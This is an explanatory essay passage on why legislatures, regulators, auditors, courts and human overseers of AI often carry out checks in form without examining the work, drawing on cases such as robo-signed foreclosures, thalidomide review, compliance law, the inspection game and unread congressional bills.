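# Formal and substantive oversight: how legislatures, regulators, peer reviewers and overseers of AI come to perform checks without checking

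## What is the difference between formal and substantive oversight?

In oversight, one party examines another's work and can approve, correct or stop it. Legislatures oversee governments, regulators oversee manufacturers, auditors examine company accounts, peer reviewers read research papers, and people now sign off on decisions that AI systems propose. In any of these settings, an overseer can complete every required step and still not know whether the work is sound.

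Two American cases show the contrast. Jeffrey Stephan headed the document team at the lender GMAC, later Ally Financial. His job was to check that foreclosure papers were accurate and legally justified, then sign them in front of a notary. In 2010 the ABA Journal reported his admission that he signed the papers without checking them and without a notary present. He signed 10,000 documents a month, which left about a minute and a half for each if he worked eight hours every day of the month. Fifty years earlier Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist at the US Food and Drug Administration, had to decide on an application to sell the sedative thalidomide, which was already on sale in Europe. On 10 November 1960, just as her time to decide ran out, she wrote to the manufacturer, Richardson-Merrell, that its animal and human studies were incomplete and that it had not looked at long-term safety, according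 to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* The agency never approved the application. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 2,500 German babies, compared with 17 cases in the United States, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026).

An **oversight body** is a person or organisation whose task is to examine another's work and who can approve, correct or stop it. **Formal oversight** means carrying out the prescribed steps of a check, such as a vote, a signature, an audit or a review. **Substantive oversight** is examination that can find a fault in the work and lead to its correction. Kelsey did both, while Stephan did only formal oversight. A reviewer who reads sound work carefully and finds nothing wrong has still overseen it in substance, so the outcome of a single review rarely settles which kind it was.

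Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality Perspectives and Empirical Evidence*, found little agreement on what "audit quality" means and proposed defining it by accuracy. They based this definition on the purpose that auditors state in every report, which is to give confidence that the financial statements present the company's position fairly. This standard is substantive because an auditor could follow every required step and still fail to meet it.

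### The chain that a check has to complete

For a check to correct a fault, five things have to happen in order. The overseer gets the relevant information, examines it, recognises the fault, has the authority to do something about it, and does it. The chance that a given fault ends up corrected is the product of the chances at each link:

P(corrected) = P(informed) × P(examines) × P(recognises) × P(has authority) × P(acts)

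Each factor is conditional on all the earlier ones having gone well. P(recognises), for example, is the chance that the overseer recognises the fault, given that they have the information and have examined it. The formula is therefore exact and does not assume that the links are independent. It leaves out second overseers and lucky accidents, so it describes what one check contributes.

With all five links at 0.9, the check corrects 59% of faults. If the examination link falls to 0.02 and the other four stay at 0.9, the check corrects 1.3%. Improving the strong links then achieves almost nothing. Perfect information raises the result only to about 1.5%, whereas raising the examination link to 0.5 brings it to 33%. Giving an overseer more documents or wider powers may therefore do little to improve the check if nobody reads the documents.

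Real checks fail at different steps, and in Canada the first step was missing for a time. The authorities approved thalidomide for sale in April 1961, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Thalidomide in Canada*. Before then, lax laws let Richardson-Merrell give samples to physicians without any authorisation or verification, according to Thalidomide.ca's *The Canadian Tragedy*. American doctors also received samples, under the guise of early clinical trials, so even Kelsey's check could be bypassed.

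Stephan's case was not the only one to fail at the second link. He testified that neither he nor his team had verified anything. ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal* collected testimony from other signers, including a Chase employee who had no personal knowledge of what she signed but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge."

The third link can fail even when the evidence is in plain view. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for airport baggage screeners. The fourth link fails wherever a reviewer is allowed to comment but not to block.

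A failure at the fifth link is perhaps the hardest to see from outside, because the earlier links have all worked. The Federal Reserve reviewed its own supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, and concluded that its supervisors had identified risks at the bank but had not done enough to get them fixed in time. One cause it listed was that supervisors favoured consensus and kept gathering evidence while the bank deteriorated. Other overseers fail to act because of regulatory capture, in which the regulated industry steers regulation towards its own interests.

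*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), a paper about people who supervise AI systems, gives a similar list of conditions for the overseer. It says an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power (the ability to influence the system), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation and of what an intervention would do), self-control, and fitting intentions (wanting to do the job properly). These conditions can fail together. In the paper's example, someone who loses self-control through a seizure may lose knowledge and power at the same moment, and an exhausted reviewer presumably loses some of all three. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on the four conditions and says that designers may be unable to stop an overseer with bad intentions, although satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

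The "if and only if" is a little too simple for this report. According to the 2024 paper itself, different settings require different levels of knowledge and power. Even a willing, alert, well-informed overseer with full authority will miss some faults, and how many has to be measured.

### A thousand files

Suppose 1,000 files arrive for approval and 50 of them are faulty. Overseer A approves them all. Overseer B reads the files, catches 30 of the 50 faulty ones and wrongly stops 38 of the 950 sound ones.

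| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty files stopped, of 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Sound files stopped, of 950 | 0 | 38 |
| Right decisions, of 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 942 (94.2%) |
| Faulty files among those passed | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 20 of 932 (2.1%) |

A catches no faulty files, but finishes sooner, leaves no backlog, is right more often, and gets no complaints from the 38 people whose faultless files B held up. A manager who looked at speed, completion and accuracy would promote A.

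Two other measures show the difference. The **detection rate**, the share of real faults that a check finds, is 0% for A and 60% for B. The **false-alarm rate**, the share of sound files that the overseer stops, is 0% for A and 4% for B. Both rates are needed, since an overseer who stopped every file would have a perfect detection rate.

Accuracy is misleading here because sound files outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1 and so dominate the average. If *p* is the share of faulty files, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then reading the files adds *p* × *d* correct decisions per file and loses (1 − *p*) × *f*. B is therefore more accurate than A only when *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *f*/*d*. With B's figures, the break-even point is 6.25% faulty files, so B scores higher than a rubber stamp when 7% of files are faulty and lower when 5% are, even though B reads equally well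 in both cases.

Accuracy also gives a missed fault and a wrongful stop equal weight. B prevents 30 missed faults but makes 38 wrongful stops, so (leaving aside the time B spends) B is the better overseer whenever a missed fault does more than about 1.3 times the harm of a wrongful stop. The ratio is surely far higher for a drug that deforms children, but it may be lower for a late parking permit, and then signing everything would be defensible.

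A similar real case comes from weather forecasting. In 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 forecasts of whether tornadoes would form in particular regions. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page on forecast verification, gives the full count. Finley was right 96.6% of the time, but a critic pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Yet Finley correctly forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes, a detection rate of 55%, while always forecasting "no tornado" would have missed them all.

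Forecasters also report a "false alarm ratio", the share of alarms that turn out to be false, which is easy to confuse with the false-alarm rate defined above. Finley issued 100 tornado warnings and 72 were false, so his ratio was 72%. His false-alarm rate was only 2.6%, because those 72 false alarms were spread over 2,752 occasions without a tornado. Overseer B has a ratio of 56% and a rate of 4%, so someone who wanted B removed would quote the ratio.

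According to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, General William B. Hazen ended Finley's forecasts in 1887 because he believed that predicting a tornado would do more harm than the tornado itself. He may have judged poorly, but he was at least weighing the harm done by warnings against the harm done by missed tornadoes, and an accuracy figure cannot show which is greater.

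The example of the thousand files is unrealistic in giving the number of faults, 50. An ordinary overseer's log would show that B stopped 68 files and A stopped none, but not how many faults got through.

### What procedure is good for

Formal procedure is useful in several ways even when it finds no faults. The foreclosure affair, for example, came to light through procedure. Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer in Maine representing a homeowner without pay, noticed that one GMAC employee, Stephan, had signed several of the documents in the case. ABA Journal's *How 2 Pro Bono Lawyers Uncovered Robo Signer Halting Foreclosures* describes how Cox questioned Stephan under oath, and how the testimony helped halt foreclosures in 23 states. Cox could do this because the rules required a named person to sign, which gave him someone to question, and because a court case gave the homeowner a chance to contest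 the claim.

Kelsey also relied on procedure. The rules gave the agency 60 days to decide, but a reviewer could restart the clock by declaring an application incomplete. She used this rule to get more time for a real examination.

Fixed steps also protect equal treatment. If every applicant goes through the same steps, an official who wants to favour a friend has to depart from them where others can notice. A check can also act as a deterrent, because people who expect someone to read their file may take more care with it. If the prospect of review led applicants to fix 20 of the 50 faulty files before submitting them, even Overseer A's signature would have done some good, despite a detection rate of zero. That effect might not last long once applicants found out that A does not read the files.

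Formal oversight can also do harm. Auditing can distort the work of the organisation being audited, as Power's *The Audit Society* (1999) argued. Someone who signs to certify that they have read a document, when they have not, misleads everyone who later relies on the signature, whereas leaving the space blank would at least have warned them.

### Never worked, decayed, or merely light

A check that people call empty may never have worked, may have worked once but deteriorated, or may be light on purpose because faults are rare and finding them would not justify examining every case closely. Each of these conditions calls for a different response.

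Auditors have terms for part of this distinction. O'Reilly's *AU-C 265 Communicating Internal Control Related Matters Identified in an Audit*, which reprints definitions from a US auditing standard, separates deficiencies in design from deficiencies in operation. A design is deficient when a necessary control is missing, or when the control would not meet its objective even if everyone followed it. Operation is deficient when people do not carry out a well-designed control as designed, or when the person responsible lacks the authority or competence to perform it. A deficiency in operation may have existed from the start, so showing that a check has decayed also requires evidence that it used to find faults. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US audit regulator's standard for examining a company's internal controls, requires every report on such an examination to warn that compliance with procedures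 may deteriorate.

Whether a light check is reasonable depends on the thing overseen. Auditing rules in Justia (2010) distinguish inherent risk, how prone an item is to misstatement before anyone considers the controls, from control risk, the chance that the controls fail to prevent or catch a misstatement in time. A light check is reasonable when inherent risk is low. If Overseer B had the same skill but only five of the thousand files were faulty, B would catch three of them and wrongly stop about 40 sound files, some 13 for every fault caught. It would make sense to read a sample instead. A light check remains substantive if the overseer still finds faults in the files he or she reads, and can read more of them when the risk rises. The PCAOB lets auditors cut back their testing where risk has fallen, but tells them to vary the tests from year to year so that the company cannot predict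 them.

All three conditions can look the same from the outside, because a year can pass under any of them without a fault being caught. If exactly one of the thousand files were faulty, B would have a 40% chance of missing it and so of catching no more real faults than A, although B's log would still list about 40 sound files wrongly stopped. The PCAOB's standard avoids this problem by basing the severity of a weakness on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the control will fail to stop a misstatement, whether or not one has occurred.

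People also miss more of what they are checking for when it is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight. The comparison is imperfect because the second reading took place in a laboratory, where no patient's treatment was at stake, but the radiologists did better there even though one would expect lower stakes to make them less careful.

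*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers became much more reluctant to report one, while their ability to tell a target from a non-target did not reliably change. The direction of the shift seems solid, but its size is uncertain. Smaller studies found larger effects, which may point to publication bias, and the shift was stronger when searchers learned after every trial whether they had been right, which few overseers ever find out. A check that starts out light for good reasons can therefore come to catch a smaller share of faults with no change in the rules or the staff. If the loss comes from reluctance to report faults, teaching the staff what a fault looks like may not reverse it.

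## Why do overseers keep the procedure and lose the scrutiny?

Anyone can find out whether an inspector made the visit and signed the form, but finding out how carefully the inspector looked is much harder. Looking carefully also takes time and starts arguments, and most of that burden falls on the overseer. An oversight body under pressure is therefore likely to keep the visible part of its work and cut back on the rest, perhaps without anyone deciding to. Sociologists, lawyers and economists have described several ways this happens.

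### Structures adopted for approval

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many firms and public bodies have departments, rules and inspections because outsiders expect them. Most theories of organisation at the time held that these existed to coordinate the work.

On this account, laws, professions and public opinion establish what a proper hospital or company has, such as a safety unit or a personnel department. An organisation that adopts these structures gains legitimacy, and with it money and some protection from blame, whether or not they improve its work. But general rules fit particular cases badly, and rules from different sources conflict, so managers who enforced them closely would mainly create a public record of inefficiency and inconsistency. Managers instead leave the official structure in place, let staff solve practical problems informally,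 and inspect lightly. The result is **decoupling**, a lasting gap between an organisation's official procedures and what it does.

In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, a hospital has to give a sick worker accepted treatment from a qualified doctor, but whether the treatment works matters less to the hospital's standing. They wrote that hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates and that schools play down measures of achievement. That was almost fifty years ago, and many hospitals and schools now have to publish such results.

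Outside overseers such as accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government agencies accept credentials and vague goals at face value because this makes for a more stable relationship than inspection does. Inspecting people publicly suggests that they may be incompetent or dishonest, which lowers morale and confidence. The paper also notes that the US federal government was keen to evaluate social services run by states and localities, but usually did not evaluate the programmes it fully controlled.

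None of this requires fraud, and people in a decoupled organisation often believe in it and work hard behind the scenes to keep it running. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether such organisations serve society worse overall, since staff who trust one another may do better work than staff under constant inspection. Their paper is purely theoretical. It gives examples and six propositions and suggests studies to test them, so it explains how a gap could arise but doesn't show how common such gaps are.

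The theory predicts that decoupling is more likely where an organisation's product is hard to judge. Customers can judge a car, so they can demand inspection and efficiency from its maker, but schooling is hard to judge, so a school depends more on looking right. Oversight bodies seem to be more like schools, because they are supposed to leave no faults undetected, and nobody has a list of the faults they missed. If the theory is right, overseers should be especially prone to the decoupling they are there to find in others.

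### Checking the controls instead of the work

Overseers can also have a good reason to examine the work less directly. If a bank makes ten million payments a year, its auditors cannot trace them all, so they test a sample, which can be smaller if the bank has good controls, such as a second signature on every large payment. Testing the control makes sense because one broken control can let through thousands of bad payments. But the auditors then spend less of their time on payments and more on evidence that the control operates. The bank knows this and keeps neat records of second signatures. If the second signer signs without checking, as Jeffrey Stephan did, the records will be complete but will show almost nothing about the payments.

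Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made this shift central to *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that British governments had spread the methods of financial auditing across the public sector in the name of efficiency and accountability. Someone who cannot judge surgery or teaching can still judge whether a hospital or university has a system for controlling it. The organisations then reshape themselves so that there is something to audit. British universities, for example, must now report on the social and economic impact of their research as well as its quality, so they need people to collect the evidence.

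*Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) discusses three weaknesses that critics found in *The Audit Society*. The book concentrated on Britain, so its conclusions may not hold elsewhere. It had no theory of how the effects of auditing persist and change. It also tended to "sample on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because they show the outcome in question. This last weakness is probably the most serious here, because studying only audits that turned into paperwork cannot show how common such audits are.

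Power gives his fullest answer in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), which asks why auditing keeps growing when so many of the people who live with it complain about it. His explanation centres on the audit trail, the chain of records that lets someone trace a reported figure back to its source. Employees have to produce these records repeatedly, and even if they know how much the figures leave out, they gradually come to treat them as plain facts about performance. They then make such records out of habit, refine them, and extend them to new areas beyond what the rules require.

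The same model led Power to a more favourable view of auditing. A hospital may value something for years but be unable to act on it because nobody records it. Accounting can turn that vague value into something staff can see and manage. He cites the accounting scholar Anthony Hopwood, who observed that hospitals could not use the economists' idea of the cost of patient care until accountants gave them a way to calculate it. Power therefore weighs the well-documented harms of auditing against this kind of benefit.

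This model answers the critics only in part. It supplies the mechanism that the book lacked, but it cannot fix the sampling problem, because a theoretical model cannot show how many audits went well. That would take a sample of audits chosen without regard to their outcomes. Correcting the concentration on Britain would likewise take studies of other countries. Power calls the model a possible research agenda.

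### When courts accept the structure as proof

A gap between procedure and practice would matter less if someone eventually tested the procedure. Courts are well placed to do this because they can compel documents and sworn testimony, and sworn testimony exposed Stephan. But US law has also given companies strong reasons to set up compliance structures, and judges have often accepted those structures without testing them.

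Since 1991, judges following the federal sentencing guidelines have multiplied an organisation's base fine by a number between 0.05 and 4, depending on how culpable it was. An "effective" compliance programme can cut the fine by up to 60%. To qualify, a programme needs a written code of conduct, training, monitoring, a safe way for employees to report violations, and a senior person in charge. Early drafts offered no such discount, and business groups lobbied hard for one.

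Krawiec argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that this arrangement rewards imitation. The outward signs of an effective programme are easy to copy, and courts and regulators find it hard to tell whether a programme works, especially after a violation. A firm that profits from breaking the law can therefore set up the programme, carry on as before, and pay less if caught. Honest firms have to buy the same programme, because some employee will eventually break the law and a firm without a programme will then look careless.

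Only two organisations received the sentencing discount between 1994 and 2001, which is awkward for this argument. Krawiec thinks the most likely explanation is that most convicted organisations were small firms that had no programme, or did not qualify because senior managers took part in the crime. Large firms, she adds, usually settle before sentencing, and their programmes count in the negotiations. This is plausible, but a programme's effect on negotiations is harder to measure than its effect on sentences.

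She also claims that nobody had shown that these programmes prevent misconduct. Over 90% of Fortune 500 companies had an ethics code, yet she found only three large studies that tested the kind of programme the guidelines recommend, and none found a deterrent effect. One compared the codes of 485 corporations with four federal agencies' actions against them between 1973 and 1980, and found little relationship. The most recent compared firms' programmes with their violations of workplace safety law. The programmes made no difference overall, but firms with more of the recommended structures had more wilful and repeated violations. The researchers suspected that managers were using the programmes as cover. Firms with a bad record may also adopt programmes because of it.

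Three studies of firms that chose their own programmes cannot settle whether programmes deter misconduct. They strongly support Krawiec's narrower claim, that the law rewarded programmes far more than the evidence justified, but give weaker support to her suggestion that programmes do not deter at all. She accepts that most managers probably do want to prevent violations and may use their programmes to do so. Other studies she cites found that top management's attitude and the way a firm rewards its staff influence misconduct, and a judge cannot easily assess either from a policy manual.

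Lawyers and sociologists call it **symbolic compliance** when an organisation adopts structures that signal obedience to a rule without changing the conduct the rule was aimed at. The sociologist Lauren Edelman's theory of **legal endogeneity** holds that organisations help shape the meaning of the laws that regulate them. *The endogeneity of legal regulation* (1999) illustrates this with internal grievance procedures for employees who allege discrimination. American civil rights law banned discrimination at work but did not say which internal structures would satisfy it. Professionals recommended grievance procedures modelled on the courts, and employers adopted them to reduce costs and signal compliance. Judges then began to treat these procedures as part of fair treatment. The professionals' advice became sound because the procedures now helped employers in court, even if they had done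 nothing to reduce discrimination.

Edelman and four colleagues tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. They found in *When Organizations Rule* (2011) that judges became more inclined over the years to infer from the mere presence of such structures that an employer had not discriminated. Judges did so most when the employee had little clout and when the case depended on something a judge could not observe, such as an employer's intent.

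Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used the same opinions to ask who won. They counted judges as deferring when they relied on a structure without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it was not. Their starkest example is *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), a New York case. The employer's policy told employees to report harassment first to their immediate supervisor, who in this case was the alleged harasser, and did not promise to protect them from retaliation. The court acknowledged both defects but still ruled for the employer, because "the law is very clear that any reasonable policy will do." In another case, a man who alleged race discrimination had lost his job in what the employer called a reduction in force. The appeal court did not ask whether the reduction was real, although he was the only person who lost his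 job.

Judges sometimes do better. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), the company said that its rule against employing relatives had prevented a woman's promotion. The court read the rule, looked at how the company had used it, and ruled for the woman. The promotion would not have broken the rule, and the company had often ignored it for men whose wives worked there.

Judges scrutinised an average of 0.42 structures per opinion and relied on another 0.40, roughly half the total, without scrutiny. Employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred, even after Krieger and colleagues controlled for claim type, court level, employee characteristics and year. The effect was larger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees, so general sympathy for employers is unlikely to explain it.

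The direction of cause is less certain, because a judge who has already concluded that the employer should win may mention the policy to justify that decision. The study also did not measure whether the judges decided correctly. Some compliance structures do have an effect. Earlier research that Krieger and colleagues cite found that agreements with goals and timetables increased the number of women and minority managers where the firm had to answer for the results, while diversity training did little.

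### Rewarding what can be counted

A manager who wants reviewers to be careful has the same problem as the judges, on a smaller scale. The manager can count finished files but cannot easily tell how well anyone read them.

Suppose a reviewer works eight hours a day for a flat salary and does not mind how much of that time goes to clearing files and how much to reading them closely. The manager then adds a small bonus for each file cleared. An hour of clearing now pays more than an hour of close reading, so the reviewer spends all eight hours clearing. Without the bonus, the reviewer would have had no reason to refuse a request to spend half the day reading closely.

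In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the general version of this problem. They showed that when two tasks compete for a worker's effort and the employer can measure only one, the best bonus for the measurable task may be none. Their best-known example is a teacher paid by pupils' test scores, who has reason to neglect teaching curiosity and creative thinking. The result assumes that workers will do a reasonable job for a flat salary. It also doesn't hold if the tasks support each other. If careful reading made a reviewer faster at clearing files, a bonus for clearing files would encourage both. A reviewer who hates to miss a fault might also keep reading carefully despite a small bonus, though perhaps not despite a large one or a threat of dismissal.

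A manager who rewards something closer to scrutiny, such as the number of faults an inspector reports, runs into **Goodhart's law**. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Before there is a target, inspectors who report more faults may well be the ones who look harder. Once the manager sets a target of five faults a visit, every inspector finds a missing label or an undated form. The count rises and no longer distinguishes the careful inspectors from the rest. This happens faster the more easily people can produce the number without doing the work behind it.

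### What a miss costs the overseer

So far this section has mostly left out how the overseen party reacts to the overseer. The **inspection game**, a standard model in game theory, includes the choices of both. A firm decides whether to violate a rule and an overseer decides whether to inspect, neither knowing the other's choice. Inspecting lowers the overseer's payoff by *c*, and a violation that goes uninspected lowers it by *L*. A violation raises the firm's payoff by *g*, and getting caught lowers it by *F*. The overseer's payoff comes first in each cell.

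| | Firm complies | Firm violates |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer inspects | −*c*, 0 | −*c*, *g* − *F* |
| Overseer does not inspect | 0, 0 | −*L*, *g* |

Assume that *F* is greater than *g* and that *L* is greater than *c*. If the overseer always inspected, the firm would comply, and inspecting would be a waste of money. If the overseer never inspected, the firm would violate, and inspecting would be worthwhile. Neither policy is stable, so in equilibrium the overseer inspects at random and the firm violates at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing.

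The firm is indifferent when its gain from violating, *g*, equals the expected penalty, *qF*, where *q* is the probability that the overseer inspects. The inspection rate is therefore *g*/*F*. The overseer is indifferent when the cost of inspecting, *c*, equals the expected cost of not inspecting, *pL*, where *p* is the probability that the firm violates. The violation rate is therefore *c*/*L*.

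With *c* = 1, the firm violates 20% of the time if the overseer's loss from a miss, *L*, is 5, and 2% of the time if it is 50. If *c* is greater than *L*, the overseer never inspects and the firm always violates.

The violation rate does not depend on the penalty *F*. When *g* = 1, *F* = 4 and *L* = 5, the overseer inspects 25% of the time, the firm violates 20% of the time, and 15% of all occasions end in an undetected violation. If the penalty doubles to 8, the overseer can restrain the firm with half as many inspections and cuts back to 12.5%. The firm still violates 20% of the time, and undetected violations rise to 17.5%. This result holds only if the overseer is free to cut inspections. If a law held them at 25%, the higher penalty would make violation unprofitable and the firm would stop.

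The violation rate depends on *L*, the overseer's own loss from a miss, and not on the public's loss. A faulty drug might do enormous harm while the official who approved it loses very little, because the harm appears years later or because the public blames the manufacturer. Regulatory capture can also lower *L*, for example if the official hopes to work for the industry. Paperwork can lower it too, because an overseer with a completed form is safe from blame if courts and superiors accept the form as proof of diligence. If that reduced *L* from 50 to 5, violations would rise from 2% to 20%, even with every inspection rule still in place. If the form also took as long to fill in as the inspection, *c* would double and violations would reach 40%.

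The model makes strong assumptions: both sides know all the costs and care about nothing else, inspections never raise a false alarm, and an inspection always catches the violation in time to spare the overseer the loss. If we relax the last assumption so that an inspection catches only a share *d* of violations, the inspection rate becomes *g*/(*dF*) and the violation rate becomes *c*/(*dL*). With Overseer B's 60% detection rate from the thousand files, and *L* = 5, the violation rate rises from 20% to 33%.

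Overseers may become somewhat worse at spotting violations when violations become rare, and firms that notice will violate a little more. Evans and colleagues found such a drop in detection among radiologists looking for cancers. Cancers do not respond to inspection as firms do, but the radiologists' figures give an idea of the size of the effect. With *L* = 50, their detection rate of 88% when cancers were common gives a violation rate of 2.3%, and their rate of 70% when cancers were rare gives 2.9%. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without using available contrary evidence, would also lower *d*.

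In this model, an overseer who can make a binding promise does much better. With *g* = 1 and *F* = 4, a promise to inspect slightly more than 25% of the time makes violation unprofitable. The firm then always complies, and the overseer spends about 0.25 on inspections, compared with an expected cost of 1 without the promise. But the overseer finds nothing year after year, so each inspection looks like wasted money. The overseer is strongly tempted to stop inspecting, and violations return once it does.

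A rule that requires inspections whatever they find protects the overseer from that temptation, which is perhaps the best argument for formal procedure. But a rule can bind people only to what somebody can verify, such as the visit and the signature. An inspector who has to make the visit still chooses how hard to look, and that choice still depends on *L*.

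## How closely do legislatures examine bills and government agencies?

Legislatures record how members vote but not how much of each bill they read, so evidence about reading is indirect. It comes from members' admissions, interviews, the number of hours between a bill's release and the vote, and passages that appear word for word elsewhere.

### A clause on pages 278 and 279

On 22 May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending bill of just over 1,000 pages, by 215 votes to 214. A section on pages 278 and 279 barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill, but on 3 June she wrote on X that she "would have voted NO if I had known this was in there," Fox News reported. If she alone had switched, the bill would have failed by 214 to 215, although party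 leaders would probably have dropped the section or found another vote first.

The section was 450 words long, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact (Tuquero, 2025). Greene could have read it in just over two minutes at 200 words a minute, if she had known where to find it.

Other members knew about the moratorium on state AI regulation. The chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee released the text on Sunday 11 May, as Hendrix (2025) reported in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*. Three days later the committee rejected an amendment from its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, to remove the section, according to Inside Global Tech's *House Republicans Push for 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025). IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reported that another Democrat, Luz Rivas, tried again in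 the Rules Committee and lost. These votes disprove Greene's claim, quoted in FOX 10 Phoenix's *MTG says again she will oppose Trump's Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), that none of the bill's opponents had "said a single word about this clause until I went public."

It is easy to see how Greene missed the warnings. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025) lists 29 Democratic amendments that came to a vote over the two days, and the Republican majority defeated all of them. A Republican who heard that Democrats objected to the AI section would have learned very little, because they objected to everything around it too. Greene told Fox News that she should have been able to trust her own party.

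Another Republican, Mike Flood of Nebraska, told a town hall that a provision making it easier for the government to defy court orders was "unknown to me when I voted for that," according to The Daily Beast's *Town Hall Erupts at GOP Rep's Confession About Trump's 'Beautiful' Bill*. Deadline Detroit's *Michigan GOP Congress Members Voted for Big Beautiful Bill* reported that 21 members had written to the Speaker two days before the vote to object to that provision. Other members may well have missed provisions and kept quiet about it. After Greene admitted that she had, a Democratic congressman and a conservative commentator publicly scolded her and told her to read the bill.

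The Senate took 40 days to reach its own vote on the AI section. Its Byrd Rule bars budget bills from including provisions that mainly concern something other than the budget, so Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the section as a condition on federal broadband money. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* describes what followed. The Senate's parliamentarian accepted the rewrite under the rule, but 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states opposed the section. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned the deal and proposed removing the section. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, a count that the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* confirms.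 Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against removal. The bill became law on 4 July without the section.

The Senate was less united than the count suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the section, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, after his compromise had collapsed and he had little left to defend.

Senate Democrats also made clerks read the whole bill aloud, "cover to cover," as one Democrat put it in the Congressional Record (2025). A clerk who reads a bill aloud completes the required step, but no senator has to listen.

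### How leaders control information

Greene had relied on her party to tell her what mattered, as most members do on most bills. Curry's *Information Control* (2011) studied how House leaders use that reliance. He interviewed 30 members and staff, and analysed 275 important bills from 2001 to 2008. He makes the same argument in his later book, *Legislating in the Dark* (2015).

Curry opens with the economic stimulus bill of February 2009. Negotiators filed the final text, which ran to 1,100 pages and 175,000 words, at about 10:30 p.m., and the House had passed it by 3 p.m. the next day. Members had about 13 hours before debate began, but reading the text at 200 words a minute would have taken 14.5 hours. The bill had grown by more than 60,000 words since the House first passed it less than two weeks earlier.

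To find out whether leaders generally hurry the bills they care about, Curry measured the time between a committee's report on a bill and the start of floor debate. He identified priority bills in two ways, by whether a bill's topic matched that of a bill with a number reserved for the Speaker, and by whether the president had mentioned the topic in that year's State of the Union address.

| How Curry identified priorities | Average wait, priority bills | Average wait, other bills |
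|---|---|---|
| Speaker's reserved bills | 127 hours | 228 hours |
| President's speech, when one party held the House and the presidency | 39 hours | 260 hours |
| President's speech, when different parties held them | 40 hours | 191 hours |

One 100-page energy tax bill waited two minutes. Leaders were also more likely to change a priority bill after the committee had finished with it. They used a "self-executing" provision, which changes the bill's text automatically when the House adopts the rules for debating it. About 35% of bills on the Speaker's issues had one, compared with 20% of other bills.

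Leaders presumably give priority to urgent bills, which would move quickly in any case, so the averages alone don't prove that leaders want members to know less. The interviews are better evidence. An aide in the party's vote-counting operation said of the summaries it gives members, "We often cherry pick the information." Another aide described committee briefings where staff would not answer real questions and majority-party aides who asked hard ones were reprimanded afterwards. These are anonymous recollections from 30 people, some of whom found the leaders' information more or less adequate, though they wished they had more. Members who kept pressing committee staff usually got more, but they had time to do so on only a few bills.

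Even with more time, members might not have understood what they read. One aide pointed out that five lines amending some part of the legal code mean little to anyone except the person who drafted them. Curry later argued in *To Be Effective Legislators, Members of Congress Need Expert Resources of Their Own* that most ordinary members lack the technical knowledge to see what a proposal would do. Reading the bill therefore fixes the examination step in the chain described in the first section, but may not improve recognition.

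### The Iraq estimate

Members can also leave a much shorter document unread. In October 2002, ten days before the Senate voted to authorise war with Iraq, US intelligence agencies issued a 92-page joint assessment of Iraq's weapons, which members could read under guard. Citing aides responsible for safeguarding the document, the Washington Post reported that no more than six senators and a handful of House members read past the five-page summary (excerpted in OODA Loop, 2004).

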